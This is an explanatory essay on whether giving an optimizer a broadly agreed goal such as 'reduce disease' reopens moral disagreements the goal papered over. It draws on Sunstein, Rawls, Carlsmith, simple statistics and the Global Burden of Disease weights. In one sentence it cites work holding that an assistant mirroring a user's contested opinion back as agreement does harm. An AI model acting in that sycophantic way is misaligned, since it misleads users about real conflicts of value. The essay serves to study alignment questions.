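# Does optimizing an agreed goal break the agreement behind it?

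## Agreement without shared reasons, and what an optimizer asks of it

People have an incompletely theorized agreement when they agree on a principle, a rule or an outcome but not on the deeper reasons for it or on everything that follows from it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), used the idea to explain how courts and legislatures keep working in societies whose members disagree about religion, liberty and property. Many public goals rest on such agreements. Nearly everyone wants less disease, for example, whether out of compassion, out of religious duty, or because healthy people work and pay taxes. They seldom have to compare those reasons, because most ordinary efforts against disease serve all of them.

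The agreement may break down when somebody hands the goal to an optimizer, which is any person, procedure or machine that searches a set of options for the one that scores best on an objective. Some comparisons between options depend on questions the parties never settled, such as how many years of disability are as bad as one death, or whether ageing is a disease. According to one argument, a capable optimizer must take a position on such questions, which brings back the disagreement the parties had set aside. The argument applies to health agencies and transplant formulas as much as to AI systems, though much of its urgency comes from the prospect of very capable AI.

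### Three kinds of agreement

Sunstein's first example is the protection of endangered species. Some people favour it because they think humans have obligations to species or to nature as such. Others care about ecological stability, and still others hope that some obscure plant or animal will yield a medicine. All of them can support the same statute without first persuading the others to share their reasons.

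He distinguishes three kinds of agreement, according to where people converge. In the most familiar kind, which is incompletely specified, people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, they may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Constitutions and regulatory agencies often begin this way. Legislators who cannot settle on a standard can still vote for regulation that is "feasible" or that provides "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the bargain then have to work out what the words require.

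People may also agree on a moderately general principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. For example, they may agree that a government may not discriminate by race, yet share no theory of equality and differ on whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Finally, people may agree on the outcome of a single case. Judges can agree on who wins and on a modest rule that explains the result, without agreeing on a deeper theory. Similarly, people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment.

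Sunstein mainly defends agreement on outcomes. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, advises judges to move to something more particular whenever they disagree about an abstraction. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also treats agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to making a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines as crucial to living under one.

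"Reduce disease", as a goal for an AI system, is an incompletely specified agreement, meaning that the parties accept the principle but have not agreed on the cases. The system is in roughly the same position as officials who are given "a margin of safety" and must turn it into a limit in parts per million. So Sunstein's defence of agreement on outcomes does not automatically apply to this goal, and each virtue he claims for such agreement needs checking.

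### What people gain by leaving the theory out

Sunstein lists seven advantages, several of them peculiar to courts. Mutual respect is one that reaches further. People who disagree about the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it much, out of regard for each other's convictions, and he thinks judges should do likewise when a case allows it. They could reaffirm *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, without challenging anyone's belief that a fetus is a human being. (The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, so agreement on an outcome has no guarantee of permanence either.)

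When a court reasons narrowly, the losing side also loses less. "They lose a decision, but not the world", he writes, because the court has not ruled their outlook inadmissible and they may win on another occasion. Narrow reasoning also leaves room for moral change. Judges who proceed case by case can ask again whether discrimination by age or disability resembles discrimination by race, whereas a finished theory of equality would have fixed the legal culture's views at one moment. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg, 2019) makes a similar case outside the courts, recommending incompletely theorized agreements so that societies can keep making progress while they disagree about the ideal.

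These advantages probably do not survive the move from a judge to an optimizer. A judge decides one dispute on narrow grounds, while a fixed weight in an objective affects every comparison in which it matters. Someone who thinks the weight is wrong loses all the close comparisons, in the same direction, for as long as the weight stands. That is a much greater loss than losing one decision. Moral change also becomes harder, although people can still reopen the formula if they know what is in it.

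Sunstein accepts that an agreed outcome can be bad. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that nobody under twenty may work, and the rule would still be unjust and inefficient. He also allows people to contest each other's basic commitments when those rest on demonstrable error, deny human dignity, or stand in the way of solving a genuine problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) goes much further. It draws on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later John Rawls for the view that genuine conflicts of value ought to be visible in deliberation. On that view, an assistant does harm when it mirrors a user's contested opinion back as agreement, and reopening an old disagreement may be a service. But a weight buried in an objective provides neither Sunstein's tactful silence nor an open argument, because someone has already settled the conflict and the people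 affected may never learn that there was one.

### Overlapping consensus, and two borrowings for AI

The American political philosopher Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles of justice, each from their own moral or religious outlook. It is more than a truce for the sake of peace, because every party has moral reasons for the principles. Sunstein considers the two ideas related but far from the same. Rawls is mostly interested in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein is interested in the reverse. A shared goal for an optimizer resembles Rawls's case, since people support one abstraction for many different reasons.

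Rawls's version reached the philosophy of AI first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel argues that the task for AI is to find principles people can endorse despite their differences, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He argues that even a true theory would fail to persuade everyone, and that building it in anyway would be a form of domination. Human rights are his leading candidate for an overlapping consensus. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have a decent record of preventing harm.

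Gabriel then describes a trade-off. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but don't determine which goals a system should put first. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, provide more guidance but have less support. He finds the same difficulty in the ethics codes that companies and governments have written for AI. He cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues (2019), who examined 84 documents and found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. Gabriel asks whether such words are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. Two people may both want fair AI, but one may mean only unbiased procedures while the other also means a fair share of the benefits. He concludes that it may be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI. He adds, following Rawls, that any such consensus would require people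 to still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

Gabriel welcomes disagreement about reasons but worries about disagreement over meaning, and the first can lead to the second. Suppose a wildlife agency can afford to save only one of three species: a predator its ecosystem depends on, a moss with promising chemistry, and a species of no particular benefit to anyone that is the last of its family. The statute's supporters, who differed only in their reasons, now differ about what "protect endangered species" requires.

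Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, instead borrowed Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, and for a different purpose. They considered two camps in AI policy, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, the other with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Such an agreement suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, and they thought AI policy met both conditions. The camps could cooperate, each for its own reasons, on norms for publishing research open to misuse, regulation of military AI, or measures against disinformation.

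The drawbacks Stix and Maas list matter more for optimizers than their proposal does. The kind of agreement they propose may be brittle, because the parties have not examined its limits and may discover them only by crossing them. It is also a stopgap, and a premature one could cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer some other policy. They consider the worst case to be an agreement that never gets more specific than a phrase like "responsible AI development", because the parties stop arguing about principles without gaining a concrete policy. They recommend staying close to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. This is sensible for policy, and it amounts to choosing agreement on outcomes over incompletely specified agreement, but people usually give a machine a broad goal because they could not list the outcomes in advance.

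Researchers have since become more interested in disagreement itself, a shift that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes as a "pluralist turn" in work on aligning AI with human values. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), some of that work replaces the single target with targets set by different stakeholders. Nobody then has to merge conflicting values into one ordering, which social choice theory showed long ago has limits. This approach helps when a system can behave differently for different people, but much less when they must share one health budget or when only one of them can receive a donor liver.

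### What an optimizer works with

A satellite navigation system is a small optimizer that compares routes and proposes the quickest. Gabriel describes systems trained by reinforcement learning as very powerful optimizers. These systems learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. *Optimization pressure* is how many options an optimizer considers and how far it goes for a higher score. A navigation system applies little pressure if it considers three main roads, and a lot if it considers every lane and car park in the county and sends lorries past a primary school to save forty seconds.

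Most objectives involve more than one good, so they need an *exchange rate*, the amount of one good to give up for a unit of another. A health department that would forgo preventing ten years of disability to prevent one death has an exchange rate of ten years to one death, even if nobody has written it down. A *side constraint* limits what anyone may do in pursuit of the goal, however much breaking it would advance the goal. For example, doctors may not test a vaccine by infecting people without their consent. Gabriel suspects that developers will find it hard to guarantee side constraints in a system whose learning follows an optimization function. The most promising method he knows of requires them to specify the constraints completely in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately. An *edge case* is one in which people dispute whether the goal's key word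 applies, and the standard example for "disease" is ageing.

Someone who answers all of these questions has a complete ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The ranking is *admissible* if it is consistent with the agreed goal and at least one party to the agreement would accept it.

A toy calculation shows how people can share a goal and hold different admissible rankings. Suppose the parties agree only that fewer deaths are better and that fewer years of disability are better. Score every health programme as

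score = *w* × (deaths averted) + (years of disability averted),

where *w* is the exchange rate. Any positive *w* respects the agreement. Programme A averts 100 deaths and no disability; programme B averts 1,000 years of disability and no deaths. A scores 100*w* and B scores 1,000, so A wins if *w* is above 10 and B wins if it is below. A person whose *w* is 5 and a person whose *w* is 30 have shared a goal all along, and they want different programmes. Now add programme C, which averts 120 deaths and 1,100 years of disability for the same money. C beats both of the others at every positive *w*, and while C is available neither person has any reason to find out what the other's *w* is.

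### The argument

With these terms, the argument has four steps.

1. The agreed goal fits several admissible rankings.
2. A capable optimizer meets choices on which those rankings differ.
3. To choose there is to act on one of the rankings.
4. The agreement gives no ground for preferring one ranking to another, so the ground can only come from the contested reasons.

If all four hold, then whoever builds or runs the optimizer takes a side in the original dispute, perhaps without noticing.

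The first step of the argument is nearly true by definition. An agreement is incompletely specified when people accept a principle but not its applications, and people who apply a principle differently will rank outcomes differently. The step would fail only if the goal were so narrow that every party ranked all the outcomes the same way.

Capability matters at step 2. A weak optimizer looks at a handful of options, and often one of them, like programme C, is better on every count. A thorough search discards every option that another beats on all counts. If more than one option remains, choosing between any two means getting more of one good and less of another, so the comparison depends on *w*. More capable optimizers also find new options, such as a drug that slows ageing, and so run into edge cases and side constraints that a weaker search would never have reached. The parties may still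 agree. If everybody's *w* lies between 20 and 40, for example, everybody funds programme A over B. How often the rankings differ depends on how much people differ and on which options exist, and can be learned only from actual cases.

In step 3, "act on" does not imply that the optimizer holds a moral view, or anything like one. If it picks A over B, the person whose *w* is 30 gets what they wanted and the person whose *w* is 5 does not. A coin toss could have had the same result once. Over thousands of cases, though, coin tosses would favour no one in particular, while an optimizer with a fixed objective would favour the same side each time. Its choices would then reveal an exchange rate, and someone could reasonably ask who chose it.

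*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that developers cannot avoid the problem by writing the goal in words instead of numbers. Somebody or something still has to apply the words to cases, which requires weighing values that, on Berlin's view, have no common measure. Sunstein similarly thinks that nobody can rank human goods on a single scale without distorting them. But the four steps do not depend on Berlin being right. Even if a correct exchange rate between values exists and philosophers will one day discover it, the optimizer is in the same position while the parties disagree about what that rate is.

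Step 4 looks the most vulnerable, and much of the evidence against it comes from Sunstein's own subject. Judges settle disputed cases every day without appealing to first principles, mostly by comparing the new case with old ones. The US Sentencing Commission, unable to agree on why or how much to punish, took average past sentences as its starting point. So precedent, a vote, or a lottery can provide grounds for choosing that come from neither the agreement nor the contested reasons.

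In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) asks how far precedent can go in guiding AI. He compares a language model facing a new request with a judge facing a new case, since both extrapolate from past decisions. He contrasts Sunstein with Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who thought judges must interpret the law in light of principles such as justice and fairness. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a judge who reasons by analogy needs a standard for which similarities are relevant, and analogy cannot supply one. In a hard case, a judge with no further principle can pick whichever analogy suits. Sunstein replies that general principles do worse. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case that upheld forced sterilization, Justice Holmes reasoned from the very general principle of public welfare and failed to test it against the decided cases. According to Caputo, Sunstein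 later conceded that analogy needs some theory to guide it, but still regarded it as the engine of the law.

*Buck v. Bell* is a good reason to distrust a broad goal that someone pursues without the restraint of precedent. But it also suggests where step 4 is hardest to resist, because precedent restrains a decision only to the extent that the new case resembles old ones, and a strong optimizer is likely to find options unlike any past case.

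### Where the replies aim

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough by a set standard instead of the best one. Its proponents deny that the optimizer must choose where the rankings differ. If a system stops at the first acceptable programme, it may never compare A with B, and then step 2 fails. But people still have to set the standard. If "good enough" means a minimum score, the score already contains a *w*. If it means a minimum for each good, people have to agree on those minimums, which may or may not be easier than agreeing on *w*.

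A coarse goal, one that people deliberately leave vague or only partly ordered, also removes the need to choose between A and B. The goal ranks C above both A and B but doesn't rank A against B, so the optimizer doesn't have to place either programme above the other. This is an objection to step 3. Its defenders still have to explain what happens next, because the department will spend the money on something, and leaving it in the bank is another option that the parties can rank.

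With deferral, the optimizer passes the contested choice to people. Defenders of deferral can grant that the rankings differ and that someone has to choose between A and B, but they deny that the optimizer should make that choice. Deferral works only if the system can recognize a contested choice and the people it defers to have the time and authority to decide.

The last reply disputes step 4. People may be able to agree on a number without agreeing on the reasons for it, as health statisticians have had to do. The parties would then have an incompletely theorized agreement on *w* itself, which is specific, and Sunstein thinks such agreements work best on specifics. Someone whose *w* is 5 and someone whose *w* is 30 might both accept 12, though each thinks it wrong, because the alternative is another year without a budget.

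## A thought experiment: moral views that agree until the options become extreme

People can use the same word for years without finding out that they mean different things by it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives the example of happiness in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from the worst possible to the best possible. Latin American countries rank highest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries rank highest when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet nearly everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

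Children learn the word "happiness" from easy cases like the millionaire and the prisoner. They don't learn from those cases how to compare a Finn who is satisfied with life but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who feels a lot of positive emotion but is less satisfied. Two adults might therefore give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ.

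Alexander thinks moral systems agree in the ordinary world, which he calls Mediocristan after the writer Nassim Taleb. They all imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, partly because people judge a moral system by whether it gets such cases right. But following utilitarianism far enough might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and following religious morality that far might mean filling it with people singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger who gets off at West Oakland doesn't need to know which line she is on. After that, the Red line goes to Richmond and the Green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

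Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same thought to health. Hedonists think only pleasure is good for a person, while others think getting what one wants is good for a person. Both groups want hospitals, because illness interferes with pleasure and with nearly every plan, but neither values health for its own sake. Forethought expects their agreement to break down as technology lets people aim at narrower targets. A life optimized for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy.

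Alexander has doubts about the metaphor in his title, which comes from statistics. The person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm, but usually has a pretty strong one. A religious believer, however, would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, not close to second best. If moral views are related in the way grip and arm strength are, a strong optimizer will give everyone something excellent, and people will disagree only about which excellent thing they wanted. But an outcome that one person considers ideal may be a disaster to another if moral views are more like the train lines.

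### When a harder search helps everyone

Alexander took his statistical argument from Lewis (2015), who explains it with basketball in *Why the tails come apart*. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Height helps, but so do agility and coordination. So few people are extremely tall that probably none of them is also extremely agile. Far more people are merely very tall, and a few of them will also be extremely agile, so the best player probably comes from this larger group.

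The same reasoning applies to two people who share a goal. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want less disease, and each gives every possible health programme a score. An average programme scores 0, and a programme one standard deviation better than average scores 1. Their scores follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high for two people's opinions on anything. Omar's score can then be written as

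Omar's score = 0.9 × (Ruth's score) + 0.44 × (a part unrelated to Ruth's score),

where the unrelated part is also a standard normal variable, and the 0.44 keeps the overall spread of Omar's scores at 1. An optimizer picks Ruth's favourite out of *N* programmes. Her favourite is no more likely than any other programme to do well on the unrelated part, which therefore averages zero. So Omar's expected score is 0.9 times Ruth's.

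Ruth's expected score is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a normal distribution. No exact general formula exists, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴, which works on a pocket calculator and is accurate to within about 0.01 for the numbers here.

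| Programmes searched | Ruth's expected score | Omar's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 |

The gap between their scores widens from about 0.15 to nearly 0.5. Omar can fairly complain that an optimizer working for him would have got him 4.86. But he also does far better from a search of a million programmes than from a search of ten, even though the optimizer never takes his opinion into account. The gap is always a tenth of Ruth's score, so it grows only as fast as her score does. Lewis argues more generally that the gap grows in proportion to the score, and that the top option on one measure is still the best bet for the other if nobody knows anything more.

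It also becomes less likely that one programme tops both lists. In Gwern's simulations, two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 have about an even chance of having the same top option when there are around 70 options, and the chance keeps falling as options are added. The same eventually happens with any imperfect correlation. The table supports Gwern's warning against making much of this, since a programme can miss the top of Omar's list and still be far better, in Omar's view, than anything a narrow search would have found.

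So a harder search does not by itself make a mild disagreement harmful. As long as the correlation stays positive and constant, Omar's expected score rises with each additional programme the optimizer considers. The optimizer can even use a wide search to look for options that everyone accepts.

### When their favourites become opposites

A fixed budget changes this. Suppose Ruth and Omar must divide a sum of money between malaria and depression, and that a pound does as much for one programme as for the other. Ruth gives a unit of progress on malaria a weight of 1 and a unit of progress on depression a weight of 0.9. Omar's weights are the other way round. If malaria gets a share *x* of the money, then

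Ruth's score = *x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.9 + 0.1*x*

Omar's score = 0.9*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 − 0.1*x*.

Every pound that moves to malaria raises Ruth's score and lowers Omar's. An optimizer with Ruth's weights therefore spends everything on malaria, which is the worst possible division for Omar. It would spend everything on depression if it had his weights.

Without the budget, Ruth and Omar would have seemed to agree about almost everything. Suppose they scored many proposals, each of which did a random amount of good on malaria and an unrelated random amount on depression. If the two amounts varied equally, their scores would have a correlation of 1.8/1.81, or about 0.994. Across the ways of dividing a fixed budget, the correlation is exactly −1. They agreed that more of both is better, but nobody can have more of both once the budget is fixed. A thorough search has a similar effect because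 it leaves only options that trade one benefit against the other.

Even when two views rank the options in opposite orders, the stakes may be low. Omar gives his worst division, which spends the whole budget on malaria, a score of 0.9. He gives his best division 1 and an even split 0.95. If the optimizer also found a way to double what every pound achieves, the malaria-only budget would score 1.8 for him, and he would be foolish to insist on the even split without the improvement. People with depression might disagree, because they would get nothing.

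The all-or-nothing result also depends on linear returns, meaning that the last pound does as much good as the first. Most health programmes probably have diminishing returns, because the first bed nets can go to the villages with the most malaria. Suppose the good a programme does grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. Ruth's best division is then about 55% for malaria and 45% for depression, and Omar's is the reverse. If he gets her division instead of his own, he loses about half of one per cent by his own scoring, compared with ten per cent under linear returns.

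A trade-off is therefore enough to make the parties' rankings conflict, and linear returns are enough to send all the money to one option. Neither explains the conflict Alexander had in mind, in which one person's ideal horrifies another. That conflict arises only if the optimizer reaches options the parties no longer agree about.

### Carlsmith's argument about people

*An even deeper atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from a worry about AI that he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The worry is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless future. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the values leave out boredom, and the future is a single excellent experience repeated forever.

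A statistical idea called extremal Goodhart gives some support to the worry. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being good once people make it a target. Two sets of values may be correlated over the options people have faced so far but uncorrelated over the far larger set that a powerful optimizer can search. The best option by one set of values would then be no better, by the other, than a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is worth very little to anyone.

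Ruth's favourite among 1,000 familiar programmes has an expected score of 3.24 for her and 2.92 for Omar. The optimizer then finds a million unfamiliar programmes. On average, these are as good as the old ones for both people, but Ruth's and Omar's scores for them are uncorrelated. Ruth's new favourite is almost certain to be one of the new programmes. Although neither person's values have changed, her expected score rises to 4.86 and Omar's falls to about 0. His falls further if he finds the average new programme repugnant.

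Carlsmith asks why anyone would apply this argument only to machines. As usually stated, it sets no minimum size for a disastrous difference in values, and people's values differ too. Some of his friends think a future of one repeated experience, or of pleasant lives spent in a simulation, would be fine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim at a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians at an empty one. Carlsmith asks whether, if value is as fragile as the argument suggests, most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other, like the hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

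He doesn't think so. He presents the conclusion as where some common ideas about AI lead, and he expects that very many people would do far better than paperclips if they had such power. He also points out that the argument still needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. This gap is serious, because the correlation in the example with Ruth and Omar fell to zero only because the example stipulated it.

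A remark by the AI researcher Katja Grace, which Carlsmith quotes, suggests one way the argument might fail. Faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but machines that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, two people who grew up in the same society may emphasize values differently without either lacking one altogether. The correlation between their values might then weaken on unfamiliar options without disappearing.

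There is some historical reason to expect the agreement to at least weaken. A reader's comment on Alexander's essay argues that technology has made moralities diverge. Jesuits and Confucians who met in China could roughly agree on what a prudent man was like, but nobody then had to take a position on factory farming. In medicine, for example, once a ventilator could keep a body breathing, doctors had to decide whether a patient whose brain had stopped working was dead, and people who had always agreed on who was dead turned out to disagree.

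Carlsmith treats the problem as partly one of power. People have never all shared the same values, but they have managed to live together because laws, elections and other people's resistance stopped anyone from remaking the world. Living together has involved "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do with total control. This is close to what Sunstein admires in incompletely theorized agreements, though here the division of power protects people much more than tact does.

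Another reader's comment supports that diagnosis. Population growth adds people with different values, but it mostly isn't bad for those already alive, because newcomers also bring trade and inventions. Differences in values do limited damage when no one set of values controls very much. So the danger from an objective depends heavily on how much it governs. A badly wrong weight can do only limited harm if it decides one hospital's equipment budget.

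### Do moral traditions differ in their ends or their means?

Hoffman replied in *Moral differences in mediocristan* (2018) that Alexander had the pattern backwards, because the extreme futures seem much the same to him. Songs of praise matter only if they express real appreciation, so a believer who wanted as much appreciation as possible would eventually get rid of the churches and every part of the mind not engaged in praising. Only nervous tissue experiencing euphoria would remain, probably in simulation. Hoffman finds the same picture in Dante's *Paradiso*, where the souls of the saved surround a point of perfect goodness in unchanging bliss.

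According to Hoffman, the real disagreements are about what to do now. Utilitarians try to measure the good each action would do and choose the one that scores highest. Christians try to make more people Christian and to help those near them. Jews raise children to continue millennia of work on a code of laws. Most people have no ideal end state in mind, and follow a strategy that feels right or that they grew up with.

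His argument about end states seems weaker than his argument about strategies. He makes the believer's heaven resemble the utilitarian's by assuming that believers want as much appreciation as possible from the fewest resources. Many believers would deny that a simulated fragment of a mind can worship, or that God wants worship in bulk. Carlsmith's negative utilitarians are another problem, since the empty universe they want wouldn't resemble a blissful one, however efficiently the bliss was produced.

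The argument about strategies is more convincing, but it still leaves a problem for anyone who gives an optimizer a shared goal. If people agree about distant ends but disagree about means, they will disagree about near-term decisions such as the next budget. For example, one person who wants to reduce disease may support compulsory vaccination, while another thinks doctors may only persuade. Their goals could be identical, but they disagree about a side constraint, and a system that runs a vaccination campaign must either respect that constraint or violate it.

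### Caring about each other, sharing, and converging

Readers of Carlsmith's essay objected that people care about one another's preferences, not just their own idea of a good world. If part of what Ruth wants is for Omar to get what he wants, then, as one reader argued, their preferences can't diverge at the extremes, because hers depend on his.

How much it helps to care about the other person's score depends on the kind of conflict. Suppose Ruth adds half of Omar's score to her own. In the milder conflict, where they divide the budget with linear returns, her total is 1.4 + 0.05*x*, which is still highest when malaria gets everything. She would become indifferent only if she cared about his score as much as her own. With the million unfamiliar programmes, the conflict that Carlsmith finds alarming, the same concern makes a large difference. The best new programme by her combined score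 gives Omar an expected 2.2 instead of 0, and lowers Ruth's own score by only about half a point. But this concern has to be part of the objective, and a programmer who copies only Ruth's weights on malaria and depression into a formula leaves it out.

Another reader imagined a world in which all people want plenty of good food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's goal is worthless to everyone else, yet they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everybody, because appetites have limits. Forethought describes the same possibility on a much larger scale. If most people would be nearly satisfied with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, and a minority of utilitarians wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could keep this galaxy and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

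Some wants have no such limit. Forethought points out that a person might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Carlsmith asks why developers couldn't also give an AI limited wants, if limited wants solve the problem between people.

A reply to Alexander's essay proposes building the compromise into the optimizer by having it maximize the lowest score among several moral views. For Ruth and Omar, this rule divides the budget evenly and gives each of them a score of 0.95. But the rule requires a common scale for their scores, and the choice of scale can favour one of them. If Omar doubled all his scores, the rule would give the whole budget to malaria.

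The most hopeful reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought accepts that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could bring them together. But Forethought argues against full convergence. It compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Most people are still near the start, because they have done very little moral reflection. If there is no objective moral truth, Forethought sees nothing that would bring their views back together. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of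 brain produces them most efficiently. If there is a moral truth, people might come to believe it but find it too alien to act on.

Forethought asks for near-perfect agreement about the best possible future, but a health budget needs less. Partial convergence would help Ruth and Omar. If reflection moved their weights from 1 and 0.9 to 1 and 0.99, an optimizer with linear returns would still give everything to one programme, but the loser would lose one per cent instead of ten.

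## Turning "reduce disease" into a number: the Global Burden of Disease

Two leading AI developers have adopted ambitious versions of the goal "reduce disease". Taylor (2026), who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* how it would begin to spend the $25 billion it has committed to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to the Financial Express article *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

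Hardly anyone would object to either ambition, but a foundation can't spend money on disease in general. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Director, High-Burden Diseases* defines a high-burden disease as one that causes more than 500,000 deaths or 25 million DALYs a year and that market failures have left short of research. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one lost year of healthy life. A disease can meet one threshold without meeting the other. One that kills 600,000 people in their late eighties meets the death threshold but may cause only about 5 million DALYs, while one that disables a hundred million people can meet the DALY threshold without killing anyone. Because a disease needs to meet only one threshold, the foundation doesn't have to say which disease is worse until it compares two grants.

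### What the DALY counts

The DALY comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. The World Bank published the first results in 1993. The 2023 edition, which Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025) published as *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, covers 204 countries and territories. To compare malaria with depression on such a scale, the study needs a single unit:

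DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = cases × duration in years × disability weight.

The disability weight runs from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* gives weights between 0.05 and 0.1 for low back pain and mild angina, and between 0.65 and 0.8 for severe depression and brain injury. At a weight of 0.1, ten years of back pain count as one DALY. If someone is severely depressed for two years, at a weight of 0.7, and then dies with 40 years of life expectancy remaining, the depression adds 1.4 DALYs and the early death adds 40, for a total of 41.4.

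These formulas contain an exchange rate between death and disability, the *w* of the earlier choice between programmes A and B. If a death takes away 50 years of life, it counts as much as 250 years of a disability with a weight of 0.2, or 100 years of one with a weight of 0.5. Whoever supplies the life expectancy and the weight therefore also supplies *w*, perhaps without thinking about the comparison.

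Even the number of years lost to a death depends on a choice. *The Burden of Tick-Borne Encephalitis in Disability-Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Slovenia* notes that the original study assumed a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men. Since the 2010 edition, the study has used one table for both sexes, based on the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country at each age. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that a common table prevents a death in a poor country from counting for less than a death in a rich one. But analysts who compare programmes within one country often use local life expectancies, which probably better predict how long the people saved will live. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer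 and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that counts the years a person falls short of a fixed age such as 75, so a death at 76 adds no lost years.

### Who decides how bad a disability is?

For the 1993 Global Burden of Disease results, a small panel of public health specialists sorted conditions into six classes by how much they limited everyday activities, and gave each class a weight. For the 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals worked out new weights, as Turner and colleagues recount.

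The 1996 weights came from "person trade-off" questions. In one form, experts judged how many people with a disabling condition would have to live longer for the benefit to equal the same extension for, say, 1,000 healthy people. If an expert answered 2,000, the condition got a weight of 0.5. An expert who thought the two groups' lives equally worth extending would have answered 1,000, giving the condition a weight of 0, as though it did no harm. Experts answering this question could not express the common view that blindness is a serious loss and that a blind person's life is worth as much as anyone else's. Critics objected to the method, and the 2010 study replaced it.

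The new surveys asked members of the public a simpler question. Interviewers described two hypothetical people and asked which was healthier. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* reports that each description avoided clinical language and had at most 35 words. The first round covered households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and volunteers on the internet. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* later added Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. More than 60,000 people have now taken part.

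Statisticians turn these answers into weights in two stages. First, they use the share of respondents who pick each person as healthier to estimate how far apart the two conditions are. The conditions are far apart if 95% pick the same person, and close together if only 55% do. This shows how the conditions compare with each other, but not how they compare with death. For the second stage, the researchers therefore asked some respondents to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a disabling illness. If people judge that preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition, for example, the condition gets a weight of about 0.2.

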